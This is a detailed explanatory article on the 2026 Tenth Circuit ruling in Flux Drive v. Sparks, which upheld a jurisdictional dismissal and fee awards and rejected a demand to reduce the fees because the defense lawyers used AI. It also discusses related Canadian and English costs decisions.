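# Flux Drive v. Sparks: the US appeals court ruling on lawyers' use of AI and the size of their fees

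## The lawsuit, the dismissal and the fee award

*Flux Drive v. Sparks* is a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, the federal court in Denver that hears appeals from Colorado and five neighboring states. On 30 October 2026, three judges unanimously upheld orders requiring Flux Drive, a maker of equipment for industrial motors, to pay the legal fees of three defendants it had sued unsuccessfully. The defendants' law firm had used AI, but the judges declined to lower the sum on that account, since Flux Drive had no evidence that the use of AI made the firm's hours unreasonable.

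The case made news because of an argument about AI, which raised a question that the English barrister Lee (2026) calls novel in *AI and Legal Costs*. The argument came up near the end of a fairly ordinary trade-secret lawsuit, in a dispute over who pays whose legal fees.

Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, the Denver law firm whose fees were disputed, represented the three defendants, not Flux Drive. Press coverage has sometimes confused this. *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* ("Demanded an AI discount on the legal bill"), by the Swedish journalist Colliander (2026), correctly describes a dispute over the other side's bill, but the summary line describes the court as placing the burden of proof on "the client". It was Flux Drive, the losing party, that objected to the bill, not Brownstein's clients.

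### What Flux Drive alleged

According to Colliander, Flux Drive's products make industrial motors run more efficiently. The plaintiffs were two Flux Drive companies, two related businesses (Impact Engineering and Tri-Tec Manufacturing) and Philip Corbin III, the president and chief executive of Flux Drive, Inc. and Impact. "Flux Drive" is the usual shorthand for all five.

In 2024 they sued in the federal district court for Colorado, the trial court. According to Judge Carolyn McHugh's opinion for the appeals court, *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* (McHugh, 2026), a Chinese company, PRD Technologies, and a New York company, Magnetic Drive Development and Venture, had agreed to develop a large water-cooled adjustable-speed drive. Such a drive lets an operator vary how fast a motor turns the machine attached to it. Flux Drive was to design the unit, for sale in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. John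 Qiang Rong, an engineer living in Illinois, acted as technical liaison between the two companies.

Rong attended several meetings at Flux Drive's and Tri-Tec's offices in Washington state in 2018. The plaintiffs say that over several months he worked out which employees had access to Flux Drive's trade secrets, and that around January 2020 he approached one of them, Michael Troy Sparks. Sparks, who lived in Colorado, was a senior design engineer for Flux Drive and Tri-Tec and also ran a small company, CMONSense Design. The plaintiffs say that Rong sent Sparks a "Master Services Agreement", that Sparks passed the secrets to PRD through Rong under it, and that the secrets ended up with a Chinese manufacturer of unauthorized copies.

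The plaintiffs also alleged that Rong, his wife Leigh Wang and the couple's partnership, Zyrcon Global Strategies, moved more than $20,000 into Sparks's Colorado bank accounts as "bridge financing" while the scheme was under way. They named all three as defendants alongside Sparks, CMONSense and Lijuan Zhao. McHugh calls Rong, Wang and Zyrcon "the Rong Defendants", and they are the only defendants whose legal fees were at issue.

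Against those three the plaintiffs brought six claims:

- fraudulent concealment
- misappropriation of trade secrets under Colorado law
- misappropriation of trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act
- civil conspiracy
- unjust enrichment
- conversion, which means wrongly taking or keeping someone else's property

The Rong Defendants gave a different account. Rong admitted in a sworn statement that he had met Sparks three times at Flux Drive's offices, but said these were all group meetings. He said he had emailed Sparks in 2020 only to translate and to help Sparks and PRD communicate, as a favor to a friend at PRD. He denied working for PRD, taking its money or having any authority to negotiate the agreement with Sparks.

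Wang swore that her only connection to Sparks was a $23,000 loan in March 2020. PRD had been slow to wire money to Sparks, so the couple lent Sparks $13,000 from their personal account and $10,000 from Zyrcon's. Sparks repaid the loan in less than a month.

The plaintiffs answered with an affidavit from Corbin, deposition excerpts, emails between Rong and Sparks, and a bank statement showing the transfer. McHugh thought most of this did not meaningfully contradict what the Rong Defendants had said. But the evidence included Sparks's testimony that he sent the Master Services Agreement to Rong because Rong was someone he "would supposedly report to", which fits poorly with Rong's claim to have been only a go-between.

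The case against these three defendants ended on a preliminary question, before any judge or jury decided which version was true.

### Why the three Illinois defendants left the case

That question was one of personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. This power depends on the defendant's ties to the place where the court sits. Someone who lives in Illinois can be sued there over almost anything. A court in another state needs a more specific connection. Roughly, the defendant must have directed some conduct at that state, the plaintiff's injury must arise out of or relate to that conduct, and it must be fair to make the defendant defend the case there.

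Colorado was an obvious place to sue Sparks, who lived there, but much less so for Rong and Wang. Soon after the suit began, Rong and Wang asked the district court to dismiss the claims against them and Zyrcon for lack of personal jurisdiction under Rule 12(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Their affidavits stated that they were Illinois residents, that Zyrcon was an Illinois partnership, and that none of the three had ever been present, owned property, kept accounts or done business in Colorado.

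When a judge decides such a motion on written evidence, allegations in the complaint count as true unless a defendant's sworn statement contradicts them. If the two sides' sworn statements conflict, the judge resolves the conflict in the plaintiff's favor. The judge therefore had to resolve any real conflict over Sparks's remark about reporting to Rong in Flux Drive's favor.

Flux Drive still lost. A magistrate judge, who assists the district judge, recommended dismissal. According to the case summary in Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit* (2026), the magistrate judge accepted that the Rong Defendants might have had some contact with Colorado but found that the plaintiffs had not shown that their injuries arose from it. The district judge adopted the recommendation, and the Tenth Circuit later agreed for the same reason.

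The loan probably best illustrates the difficulty. The money went to a person in Colorado, which is a tie to the state. But the injury Flux Drive complained of was the loss of its secrets to a manufacturer in China, and it isn't obvious that a loan repaid within weeks caused that. Flux Drive's theory was that the loan helped the theft, and if it could have shown this, the loan would have been a much stronger basis for suing in Colorado. The face-to-face meetings didn't support suing there either, because they took place in Washington state.

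A dismissal on this ground means that this court could not hear the claims against these people. It does not clear anyone of stealing trade secrets. If the time limits for the claims have not run out, the plaintiff can ordinarily sue again in a place that has jurisdiction. Here that would most naturally be Illinois.

### Why the losing side had to pay

Under what lawyers call the American rule, each side in most American lawsuits pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In England and much of Europe, the loser normally pays at least part of the winner's costs. If the American rule had applied here, the Rong Defendants would have owed Brownstein its full bill despite winning dismissal, and Flux Drive would have had no reason to care how Brownstein did its research.

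Legislatures can make exceptions. A fee-shifting rule makes the losing side pay the winning side's lawyers, and the amount the court orders is called a fee award. Many American fee-shifting rules let the judge decide whether to award fees, or apply only if the losing side behaved badly. Under both the federal and Colorado trade-secret statutes, for example, a defendant who wins may recover fees if the plaintiff brought the claim in bad faith.

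The Rong Defendants relied on a Colorado statute that is a good deal blunter. McHugh describes it as one that *mandates* a fee award when a court dismisses an action for lack of personal jurisdiction. That description fits section 13-17-201 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, which has three main conditions. The lawsuit must be a tort action, meaning one over a wrongful injury to a person or to property. The court must dismiss it before trial. And it must do so on the defendant's own motion under Rule 12(b), the rule that covers early objections such as lack of jurisdiction or failure to state a valid claim. (If the judge instead treats the motion as one for summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, the section does not apply.)

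Liability for fees doesn't depend on whether the plaintiff acted in bad faith or how strong the underlying accusation was. A plaintiff with an honest and possibly correct claim who sues the right people in the wrong state can still have to pay the defendants' legal fees. Flux Drive therefore owed fees to people whose conduct no court had judged. Once the dismissal stood and the statute applied, the district judge had to award some fees and could decide only how much.

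### The reasonable fee and the lodestar

The statute entitles the winning defendant to *reasonable* fees. A reasonable fee is what the work should have cost, which may be less than the law firm billed. Without this limit, a defendant who expected the other side to pay would have little reason to keep the fees down.

American courts usually start from a figure that lawyers call the lodestar:

lodestar = reasonable hours × reasonable hourly rate

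If several lawyers worked on the case, the judge does the multiplication for each of them and adds up the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm bills its client for 30 hours of a partner's time at $600 an hour and 50 hours of a junior lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The bill is $18,000 + $15,000 = $33,000. The judge finds that partners of similar skill in that city charge about $500 an hour, and that 10 of the junior lawyer's hours repeated the partner's work. The lodestar is then (30 × $500) + (40 × $300) = $27,000, which the losing side pays. The client and the firm settle between themselves whether the client still owes the other $6,000.

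The two obvious ways for a losing party to challenge a fee request are to argue that the rates are too high or that the lawyers billed too many hours. Flux Drive used its argument about AI to challenge the hours.

A judge needs the firm's billing records to work out the hours. Each time entry in them gives the task, the date, the person who did the work and the time it took. The judge typically looks for duplicated work, tasks that took too long, clerical chores billed at a lawyer's rate, and descriptions too vague to assess. The judge can strike out particular entries or cut the total by a percentage.

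### How much the court awarded

The district court made two awards. For the first, Colliander reports, it reviewed Brownstein's time records and then ordered payment of $114,663. McHugh adds that the court granted the full lodestar amount the Rong Defendants had requested, so it reduced neither the hours nor the rates.

The Rong Defendants then made a supplemental request for the cost of the work their lawyers had done since filing the original fee motion. The district court granted it "with a slight modification", as McHugh puts it.

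Reports of the case give different totals for the fees. Colliander gives $114,663, but *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight*, from the legal news service Law360, gives $183,000. Most likely, $114,663 was the first award alone and $183,000 is roughly the two awards together, which would make the supplemental award about $68,000. This split is an inference from the two published figures, but it fits the sequence of orders well.

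If this is right, the amount Flux Drive owed grew by about 60 percent after the first fee motion. Under fee-shifting, a party that must cover its opponent's fees may owe more the longer it keeps litigating.

### Three appeals, one decision

The plaintiffs appealed each of the three orders as it came, and the Tenth Circuit consolidated the appeals and decided them together.

| Appeal number | District court order | Amount | Result on appeal |
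|---|---|---|---|
| 25-1308 | Dismissal of the Rong Defendants for lack of personal jurisdiction | None | Upheld |
| 26-1013 | First fee award | $114,663 | Upheld |
| 26-1292 | Supplemental fee award | About $68,000 (inferred) | Upheld |

The plaintiffs filed their first appeal, which challenged the dismissal, before the district court had entered a final judgment. Federal appeals courts mostly hear appeals from final decisions, and an order that removes some defendants while the case continues against others is not final. The dismissal did not end the lawsuit because Sparks, CMONSense and Zhao had not been part of the Rong Defendants' motion. However, Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a district judge to enter a final judgment for some of the parties without waiting for the rest. The district judge later did so in the order that made the first fee award, without any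 request from the parties.

Both fee awards depended on the jurisdiction appeal, because the Colorado statute applies only where a court has dismissed the action. If the Tenth Circuit had revived the claims against the Rong Defendants, the awards would have lost their legal basis. The court instead ruled that Flux Drive's injuries did not arise from the defendants' Colorado contacts, which left the plaintiffs to contest only whether the fees were reasonable and whether the district court could add to them later.

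On the second of these, the Tenth Circuit found that the district court had authority to award supplemental fees after its initial judgment, according to Justia's summary. American courts generally treat legal fees as separate from the merits, so a trial court can still decide them while an appeal is pending, even though a final judgment normally ends its work on a case and an appeal normally moves the disputed issues to the higher court.

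The Tenth Circuit also held that the fees were reasonable. Its case page, *Flux Drive, et al. v. Sparks, et al*, lists the decision as a published opinion, which makes it binding precedent for federal trial courts in the circuit's six states. Flux Drive's objections to the first award included complaints about routine tasks and AI.

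## Flux Drive's case for a lower bill

According to Colliander, Flux Drive objected that the defense lawyers had billed for purely routine tasks and that their use of AI should have made the bill smaller. Lee's account of the second objection also includes the lawyers' use of online research tools.

Flux Drive wanted what lawyers and their clients call an AI discount, a reduction in a legal bill on the ground that AI did, or could have done, part of the work faster. Clients usually ask their own law firms for one. Flux Drive had no contract with Brownstein to bargain over, so it had to argue that the hours were unreasonable.

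### Routine tasks and research tools

The complaint about routine tasks is older than AI. In *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1989), the US Supreme Court said that law firms should not charge even a paralegal's rate for purely clerical work, whoever does it. Filing a document or putting a deadline in a calendar would be typical examples. A losing party can make this objection by pointing to the time entries, without showing how long the work should have taken.

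AI could strengthen the objection, since routine work is often the easiest to hand over to software and a lawyer with a good AI tool has less excuse for spending billable hours on it. But Colliander reports the two complaints as separate grounds, and neither Colliander nor Lee attributes this combined argument to Flux Drive.

The point about online research tools probably doesn't help Flux Drive much. American lawyers have searched for cases on Westlaw and Lexis for decades, so judges already allow for these tools when they estimate how long a motion takes. But most judges formed their idea of a normal bill before lawyers had generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request and can invent facts or court cases. A bill for 40 hours may look ordinary in 2026 only because 40 hours was ordinary in 2020. This is probably the best reason to take the AI complaint seriously,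 since judges who review fees rely heavily on their own experience of legal work.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the case for a discount has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A reasonable fee covers only the hours the work should have taken.
2. AI shortens legal research and drafting.
3. The firm had AI and used it on this case.
4. The firm still billed about as many hours as it would have without AI.
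5. So the firm billed too many hours, and the losing side should not pay for the excess.

As Colliander and Lee report it, Flux Drive's argument goes more or less straight from step 3 to step 5.

Step 1 is a matter of law, and Flux Drive had strong support for it. In *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983), the Supreme Court told trial judges to leave out hours that are "excessive, redundant, or otherwise unnecessary". The case was about a federal civil rights statute, but American courts use much the same approach under many other fee-shifting rules. The test does not mention any particular technology, so the number of necessary hours can fall as lawyers' tools improve.

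It is less clear how far a reasonable lawyer must keep up with those tools. *Reimagining “Reasonableness” Under Section 330(a) in a World of Technology*, an article about lawyers' fees in US bankruptcy cases, treats it as conventional wisdom that technology has made legal work faster and more accurate. It also cites guidance that lawyers should be proficient in research tools, document management systems, billing software and Microsoft Word. This somewhat supports the idea that clients and courts can expect technical competence, but proficiency in everyday office software is a much weaker requirement than having to use generative AI.

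Step 2 is a general factual claim about legal work, and at least part of it is easy to accept. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) reports that AI tools ease litigators' workflow, even though lawsuits as a whole move no faster. But a judge cannot tell from a general claim how many hours to deduct. The time saved would also depend heavily on the task. To get the Rong Defendants out of the Colorado case, their lawyers had to research the law of personal jurisdiction, where AI could plausibly save a good deal of time. They also had to obtain sworn statements from Rong and Wang about meetings, emails and a loan, where AI would probably save less.

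There seems to have been little dispute over step 3. The defendants told the court that lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research, and so accepted that there was some. Asking an AI tool for a list of possibly relevant cases and having it draft the whole brief both count as using AI, but the likely savings are very different.

Step 4 is a factual claim about this particular bill, and the argument fails without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a motion takes 40 hours without AI. AI saves 14 hours of research and drafting, but the lawyers then spend 4 hours verifying that the cases, quotations and analysis in its output are real and correct. The work should take 40 − 14 + 4 = 30 hours.

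If AI reduced the work from 40 hours to 30 and the firm billed 40, the judge should cut 10 hours. If the firm billed 30, the bill already reflects the saving, and cutting another 10 hours would deduct it twice. The firm used AI in both cases, so the judge cannot tell from that fact alone whether to cut the bill.

A challenger could try to establish step 4 by comparing the bill with what the same firm charged for similar motions before it had AI, or by having an experienced litigator estimate how long each task should take with current tools. It could also make a rough comparison with its own lawyers' hours on the same motion, though the two sides of a motion rarely involve equal work.

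The case for a lower bill can start with the billing records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, which is in the Tenth Circuit like Colorado's, described the practice in *ARUP Laboratories v. Pacific Medical Laboratory* (2023). A party claiming fees has to show how each lawyer divided the hours among specific tasks, and an opponent who thinks the fee unreasonable has to object specifically enough to give fair notice. The trial judge then has broad discretion to adjust the award. An objection that a named lawyer spent 12 hours researching a settled point, and that AI would have cut this to 5, would give the judge a much stronger basis for an adjustment than an objection that the lawyers used AI.

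### Time not spent and time not needed

Two accusations are easily confused here. One is that a firm billed for time its lawyers did not spend. For example, a lawyer might get a research memo from an AI tool, check it in an hour, and record four hours because such memos used to take four. That time entry is false, and knowingly sending it to a client or a court is professional misconduct.

The other accusation is that the lawyers spent more time than they needed. If a lawyer spends four hours on research without AI and honestly records four, the fee may still be unreasonable when a competent colleague using AI would have needed only one.

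Section 330(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code allows reasonable compensation for a lawyer's "actual, necessary services", which excludes both time that nobody spent and time that nobody needed to spend.

The two accusations require different evidence. To show that time was never spent, a challenger needs evidence of what the lawyer did that day, such as software logs or a document's editing history. An accurate time sheet defeats that accusation, but the challenger can still argue that the time was unnecessary, which requires evidence of what another competent lawyer would have done.

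Neither Colliander nor Lee reports that Flux Drive accused Brownstein of falsifying its records. The claim that AI "should have" made the bill smaller fits better with a complaint that the firm billed for unnecessary time. But that complaint is more natural against a firm that refused to use AI. If a firm used AI and recorded its hours honestly, its bill would already exclude any time the software saved. Flux Drive would then have had to argue that Brownstein's lawyers used AI inefficiently or should have used it for more tasks. Either argument is possible, but each depends on details of who did what and for how long.

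### The Ontario precedent

A party in Flux Drive's position could point to *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, a 2018 Canadian decision in which an Ontario Superior Court judge said that AI would have cut a lawyer's hours. Law Times' *Judge says AI could have been used* gives the background. Kristen Cass said she had slipped on the floor of a bar, My Cottage BBQ & Brew, in 2007 and injured her ankle. She turned down a $4,000 settlement offer from one of the defendants, Port Dalhousie Vitalization Corporation, which then won completely at a hearing in September 2018.

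In Ontario, the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so Cass, like Flux Drive, was a losing party objecting to the other side's bill. The winning company claimed $17,112.09 for its lawyers' work before the settlement offer, $23,989.51 for work after it, and $24,300.67 in disbursements, the expenses a law firm pays on a client's behalf. The total was about 65,400 Canadian dollars. Justice Alan Whitten awarded $20,000.

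Whitten made the AI remark while discussing a $900 charge for legal research. The judge thought a lawyer in this field should already know the basic law on a landlord's liability for accidents, and saw no need for outside research. He added that if counsel had used AI sources, "no doubt counsel's preparation time would have been significantly reduced".

Above the Law's *Judge Penalizes Lawyers for Not Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has the boldest reading of this in its title. The amounts don't bear it out. LexisNexis, which sells legal research software, lists the expenses that Whitten reduced or refused:

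| Expense | Claimed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical opinion | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Costs the court had earlier ordered the defendant to pay | $5,500 | $0 |
| Legal research | $900 | $0 |

These cuts total $11,400, almost exactly the $11,404.08 reduction in disbursements that Law Times reports. The research charge was about 8 percent of that reduction, and about 2 percent of the difference between what the company claimed and what it got.

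The judge's refusal to allow the $900 did not depend on AI. CanTechLaw's *Nine Hundred Dollar legal research charge disallowed on costs motion* (2019) says the charge was refused because the case was simple and called for very little research of any kind. CRIV Blog's *In Canada, Artificial Intelligence is coming… for your legal research fees?* (2018) says that lawyers would probably class the AI sentence as dicta, meaning a remark that was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts.

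Commentators disagree about another part of the reasoning. Cass's lawyer had asked why anyone should pay for precedents that are free on CanLII, a public website of Canadian law. SpringLaw (2019), a Canadian law firm, writes that Whitten agreed, while CRIV Blog says the judge would not strike the charge just because the cases were free online. Either way, the lawyer objected to paying for the research at all, and the same objection would apply if AI did not exist.

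Another reading is slightly better for Flux Drive. The AI sentence is about *preparation time*, which means lawyers' hours and not an outside research charge, and Whitten did cut the hours heavily. The company's lawyers had listed 80 hours of preparation for the motion, and the judge thought 20 or 30 more appropriate. If the $20,000 included the disbursements that survived, only about $7,100 of it was for lawyers' time, out of some $41,100 claimed. This inference from the published totals suggests that most of the reduction fell on the hours. But the reasons he gave for finding the hours excessive were "boiler plate pleadings" and the instant availability of drafting precedents. Those savings come from reusing old documents, which lawyers were doing long before they had AI.

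Whitten also did not say how much time AI would have saved. LexisNexis' *Judge Slams Attorney for Not Using AI in Court* takes the brevity of the remark as a promising sign that the judge saw AI as an established tool needing no explanation. It may simply have been a passing comment. The decision came four years before the release of ChatGPT, so Whitten is unlikely to have been thinking of the kind of software that now drafts whole briefs.

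### Other rulings on technology and legal costs

Ontario judges had doubted research bills before anyone brought up AI, and *Cass* fits with those earlier decisions. York University's *Research Cases* includes *Giuliani v. Halton*, a 2011 costs decision in a car accident case. The plaintiffs' own lawyers and clerks had recorded so much time that Justice John Murray could not see what an outside research company had added, and he assumed that its work duplicated theirs.

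Ten weeks before *Cass*, another judge of the same court, Justice Paul Perell, also wrote about AI in a costs ruling, in *Drummond v. The Cadillac Fairview Corp. Ltd.* Cadillac Fairview objected to paying $1,323 for its opponent's research on Westlaw. According to Law Times, Perell acknowledged that earlier decisions disagreed about such charges, but called computer-assisted research a necessity and said that further advances in AI were "to be encouraged". His remarks support treating research software as a normal part of legal practice, but they give Flux Drive little help because they don't address whether lawyers who use it should bill fewer hours.

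Some Canadian lawyers nevertheless saw a trend. Miller (2019), in *Using AI to improve the efficiency of legal work*, said that more judges were assessing costs in cases where AI could have reduced the billable hours, and were prepared to refuse lawyers some of their research costs. *Cass* supports this only weakly, for the reasons above, and *Drummond* hardly at all. Shane Katz, who represented the plaintiff in *Drummond*, told Law Times he was also worried that Whitten had questioned in *Cass* whether an experienced lawyer needed to do the research. Katz said that anyone hiring a lawyer would hope the lawyer researched the issue as needed.

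An English court considered a closer version of Flux Drive's argument in 2026. Lee reports that a party in the Patents Court asked Justice Richards to reduce the other side's budget for disclosure, the stage at which each side finds and hands over relevant documents. The party argued that AI should make this work cheaper. A budget estimates future work, so there were no time entries to examine, and a forecast of AI's savings might seem easier to accept at that stage. Richards declined to cut the budget on that basis, for reasons Lee considers similar to those the Tenth Circuit later gave.

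## The defendants' answer and the court's ruling

According to a Reuters report relayed by Colliander, the Rong Defendants, through Brownstein, answered the AI objection by telling the court that lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research. They also said that Flux Drive could not point to a single inflated time entry or unnecessary task.

The first answer explains why research with AI still takes lawyers' time, and it rebuts any suggestion that Brownstein charged lawyers' rates for AI output that no lawyer had read. But it doesn't show that the bill was reasonable, because a firm can check its research carefully and still bill too many hours for it.

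The second answer is stronger because it challenges the weakest step in Flux Drive's argument, the claim that the firm billed about as many hours as it would have without AI. A party asking for fees normally files its billing records with the request, so the other side can cite specific entries.

Asking for one inflated entry is a rather strict test. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI should have saved 12 minutes on each of 50 time entries. No single entry would look inflated, but the lawyers would have billed 10 hours too many. A challenger would do better to compare the total research time billed with an estimate of how long the research should have taken. Flux Drive does not seem to have done that either, since Lee writes that the court rejected its argument "for want of evidence".

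### How closely an appeals court examines a fee award

The trial judge had reviewed Brownstein's time records and granted the first fee request in full. On appeal to the Tenth Circuit, Flux Drive had to show that the judge had made a serious mistake, which is harder than showing that the bill was high.

Appeals courts usually review the amount of a fee award for abuse of discretion, a deferential test in which the judges do not work out what they would have awarded themselves. They intervene if the trial judge applied the wrong legal rule, relied on facts the evidence did not support, or set an amount no reasonable judge would have chosen.

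The Supreme Court's main reasons for this, given in *Hensley v. Eckerhart*, were that the trial judge knows the litigation better and that disputes about hours are mostly disputes about facts. In *Fox v. Vice* (2011), the Court added that the aim of fee-shifting is "to do rough justice, not to achieve auditing perfection". Arguing that AI should have cut some unknown fraction of the research hours comes close to asking for an audit.

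Two other Tenth Circuit decisions from 2026 suggest that fee awards are hard to overturn. In January, a panel found no abuse of discretion in a fee of more than $17.3 million, part of a $52 million settlement over oil and gas royalties (Mealey's, 2026, *10th Circuit Affirms $17.3M Attorney Fee Award In Fracking Royalty Dispute*). The trial court had weighed the factors in an Oklahoma statute and then checked the result against the lodestar. In *Weidner v. Doe* (2026), a panel upheld a fee award against a man who had sued under federal civil rights law and Colorado law. The award rested on section 13-17-201, the same Colorado statute as in Flux Drive's case.

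Appeals courts generally decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. Flux Drive's appeals raised at least two such questions: whether the Colorado statute applied to the dismissal, and whether the trial court could add more fees after entering judgment. The dispute over AI was about the number of hours, so it was subject to deferential review.

An appeals court also relies on the evidence the trial court had, so a party that did not give the trial judge an expert's estimate or a comparison with earlier bills normally cannot introduce one on appeal. This limit probably affected the result more than the panel's views on AI did.

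### The objection to routine tasks

The panel also rejected the complaint that the defense lawyers had billed for purely routine work. Colliander reports that the judges agreed with the defendants, who had said that Flux Drive could not identify one unnecessary task.

A task such as filing a motion can be both routine and necessary, and it can be hard to decide whether a lawyer should do it at a lawyer's rate. Many tasks mix clerical and legal work. Putting together the exhibits for Rong's sworn statement, for example, is partly clerical, but choosing which emails to attach takes legal judgment. Trial judges make many small classifications like this when they review a bill, and appeals courts rarely overturn them.

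The ruling therefore gives law firms no new permission to charge lawyers' rates for clerical work. The Supreme Court's warning against this in *Missouri v. Jenkins* still stands, and a circuit panel cannot change it.

### What AI can save and what lawyers must still check

The panel accepted part of Flux Drive's argument about AI. According to Colliander, the judges acknowledged that AI and other digital research tools can reduce the hours a task requires, and therefore the fee.

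This concession is useful to future challengers. The panel's view that better tools can lower the fee makes it hard for a law firm to argue that its choice of tools is its own business and that a judge should ask only whether its lawyers worked the hours they recorded.

The panel then pointed out that ethics rules require lawyers to verify the cases they cite. Most American states base these rules on a common model, which requires lawyers to be competent and forbids them to knowingly make false statements of law to a court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal trial court also certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims.

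Colorado Politics (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court recently amended its rules of professional conduct to warn lawyers about violations they may commit by using AI improperly. In the fall of 2025, two federal judges in Colorado had called out fake citations in legal filings within weeks of each other.

The Tenth Circuit had dealt with misuse of generative AI less than nine months before it ruled against Flux Drive. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, Inc.*, Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself, appealed the dismissal of her claims for racial discrimination and breach of contract. The panel upheld the dismissal and sanctioned her for misusing generative AI. Colliander reports that her brief contained cases invented by ChatGPT and that she had to pay the other side $1,000. According to Colorado Politics, this appeared to be the second time the court had addressed false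 AI-generated material, after a case in December 2025.

Colliander reports that the court has also proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human has checked every citation, quotation and piece of legal analysis in a filing. It would be odd for a court to propose this and then treat the hours spent on checking as waste.

The duty to verify is only a partial answer to Flux Drive's argument, because it explains why lawyers must still spend some hours on research, however fast the software is, but not how many. Before AI, lawyers already had to read the cases they cited, so some of the checking is not extra work created by using it. The panel did not need to decide whether verification takes up most of the time AI saves, which is a factual question.

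### The finding about Brownstein's hours

In the central sentence on AI in her opinion, which Colliander gives in Swedish, McHugh wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown that defense counsel's use of AI made the hours actually spent unreasonable.

Flux Drive had the burden of proof because it claimed that the bill was inflated, and it produced no evidence that the hours were unreasonable. The panel therefore did not have to decide how much time AI had saved Brownstein's lawyers. The body of Colliander's article describes the burden correctly, but the summary line wrongly puts it on "the client".

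The panel did not rule that a client must prove its own law firm's bill is too high whenever the firm uses AI, though a company that reads only the summary line could conclude that it did. A dispute between a client and its own firm depends mainly on their contract and on the duties that lawyers owe their clients, and neither played any part in Flux Drive's objection.

### Why the second award survived

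The defendants asked for the supplemental award after the district judge had entered final judgment, which raised a separate question about timing. Under the federal rules, a party has 28 days to ask the judge to alter a judgment. If a request for more fees counted as such a request, it could easily come too late.

The Supreme Court removed most of this difficulty in *White v. New Hampshire Department of Employment Security* (1982). It held that a request made after judgment for legal fees raises issues separate from the merits, so the deadline for altering a judgment does not apply to it. In *Budinich v. Becton Dickinson* (1988), a Colorado case from the Tenth Circuit, the Court held that a judgment on the merits is final even if the trial court still has to decide fees under a state statute.

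Flux Drive's case was slightly different because the judgment already included a fee award, and the later order added to it. Justia reports that the panel still upheld the addition.

Allowing such additions makes practical sense because when a winning party first asks for fees, nobody knows how long the argument over them will last. If the judge could not add anything later, the losing party could contest every line of the bill and leave the winner to pay for defending it. The Colorado statute is supposed to cover the defendants' reasonable fees, and a long dispute over the bill could use up much of the award.

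The Rong Defendants could also try to recover fees from Flux Drive for any appeal work that the supplemental award does not already cover. In *Wark v. Board of County Commissioners* (2002), the Colorado Court of Appeals allowed defendants who had successfully defended this kind of dismissal to recover their fees for the appeal as well.

### What the panel did and did not decide

Colliander opens by saying the court ruled that Brownstein's use of AI did not justify a lower fee. That is accurate for this firm and this bill, but it would overstate the ruling if read as a general rule about AI and legal fees.

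| Question | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| May a judge award full fees to a party whose lawyers used AI, if the losing side has no evidence that the hours were unreasonable? | Yes |
| Can AI reduce the hours a task requires, and so the fee? | Yes |
| Did AI save Brownstein's lawyers time in this case? | Not decided |
| Must a law firm lower its bill whenever it uses AI? | No |
| Is it unreasonable for a firm to do by hand what AI could do faster? | Not decided, since Brownstein used AI |
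| Must clients prove that their own lawyers' bills are too high? | Not decided |
| May a trial court add fees after a judgment that already includes some? | Yes |

The second answer probably carries less legal weight than the first. The panel would have reached the same result without saying that AI can reduce hours, so a later court could treat that remark as dicta. But a court is unlikely to reject it, since few people dispute that research software can save time.

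The last answer may well be the most useful to lawyers, because it settles a question of law that applies to many fee disputes, with or without AI, and doesn't depend on how much evidence one party filed.

### Which courts must follow it

The decision is a published opinion, so it binds federal trial judges in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. It also binds later three-judge panels of the Tenth Circuit, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the law.

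Many of the court's fee decisions lack this force. In *Banner Bank v. Smith*, for example, a Tenth Circuit panel ruled in June 2026 on a bank's appeal against the fees it owed after losing a contract dispute. According to a footnote, the order is not binding precedent. *Weidner* and *Amarsingh* are also unpublished orders. Lawyers may cite such orders for any persuasive value they have, but a trial judge is free to disagree with them. As a result, the court's sanction for AI-invented cases does not bind later judges, although its ruling on an AI discount does.

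Federal courts in other circuits and all state courts, including Colorado's, can take a different view. Section 13-17-201 is a state law, and the Colorado Supreme Court is the final authority on what it means. A Colorado state judge setting a fee under the statute may find McHugh's reasoning helpful but does not have to adopt it.

Even inside the circuit, the deferential test limits the precedent's effect. Suppose two federal judges in Colorado each receive a bill for 40 hours of work on a similar motion. In each case, the losing party files a report from an experienced litigator who thinks a competent lawyer with AI would have needed 30 hours. One judge finds the report convincing and allows 30. The other thinks it underestimates the time needed for checking the AI's work and allows all 40. The Tenth Circuit could properly uphold both awards.

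The AI part of *Flux Drive* therefore establishes what trial judges *may* do when a challenger has no evidence, but it gives very little guidance on how much to deduct when a challenger has some. It also does not clearly stop judges from cutting research hours based on their own experience, as they have long done when reviewing fees. A law firm could cite *Flux Drive* against a cut based only on a general belief that AI saves time, but a cut would be much harder to challenge if the judge named the excessive entries and explained the reduction.

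### Reactions and later steps

Christopher Ottele, the Brownstein partner who argued the appeal, welcomed the decision. According to Colliander, he told Reuters that AI is a powerful tool that sophisticated firms have to embrace, and that the ruling confirms AI does not replace the judgment and analysis lawyers must still bring to every court filing.

Ottele, speaking for the firm whose bill was at stake, described the ruling a little more broadly than Colliander did. The panel's point about ethics rules concerned checking the cases that lawyers cite, while Ottele's comment also covers legal judgment in general. Few people would dispute his broader point, but it does not help anyone decide how many hours a motion should take.

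Steven Miller, the Florida lawyer who represented Flux Drive and the other plaintiffs, did not answer Reuters' questions.

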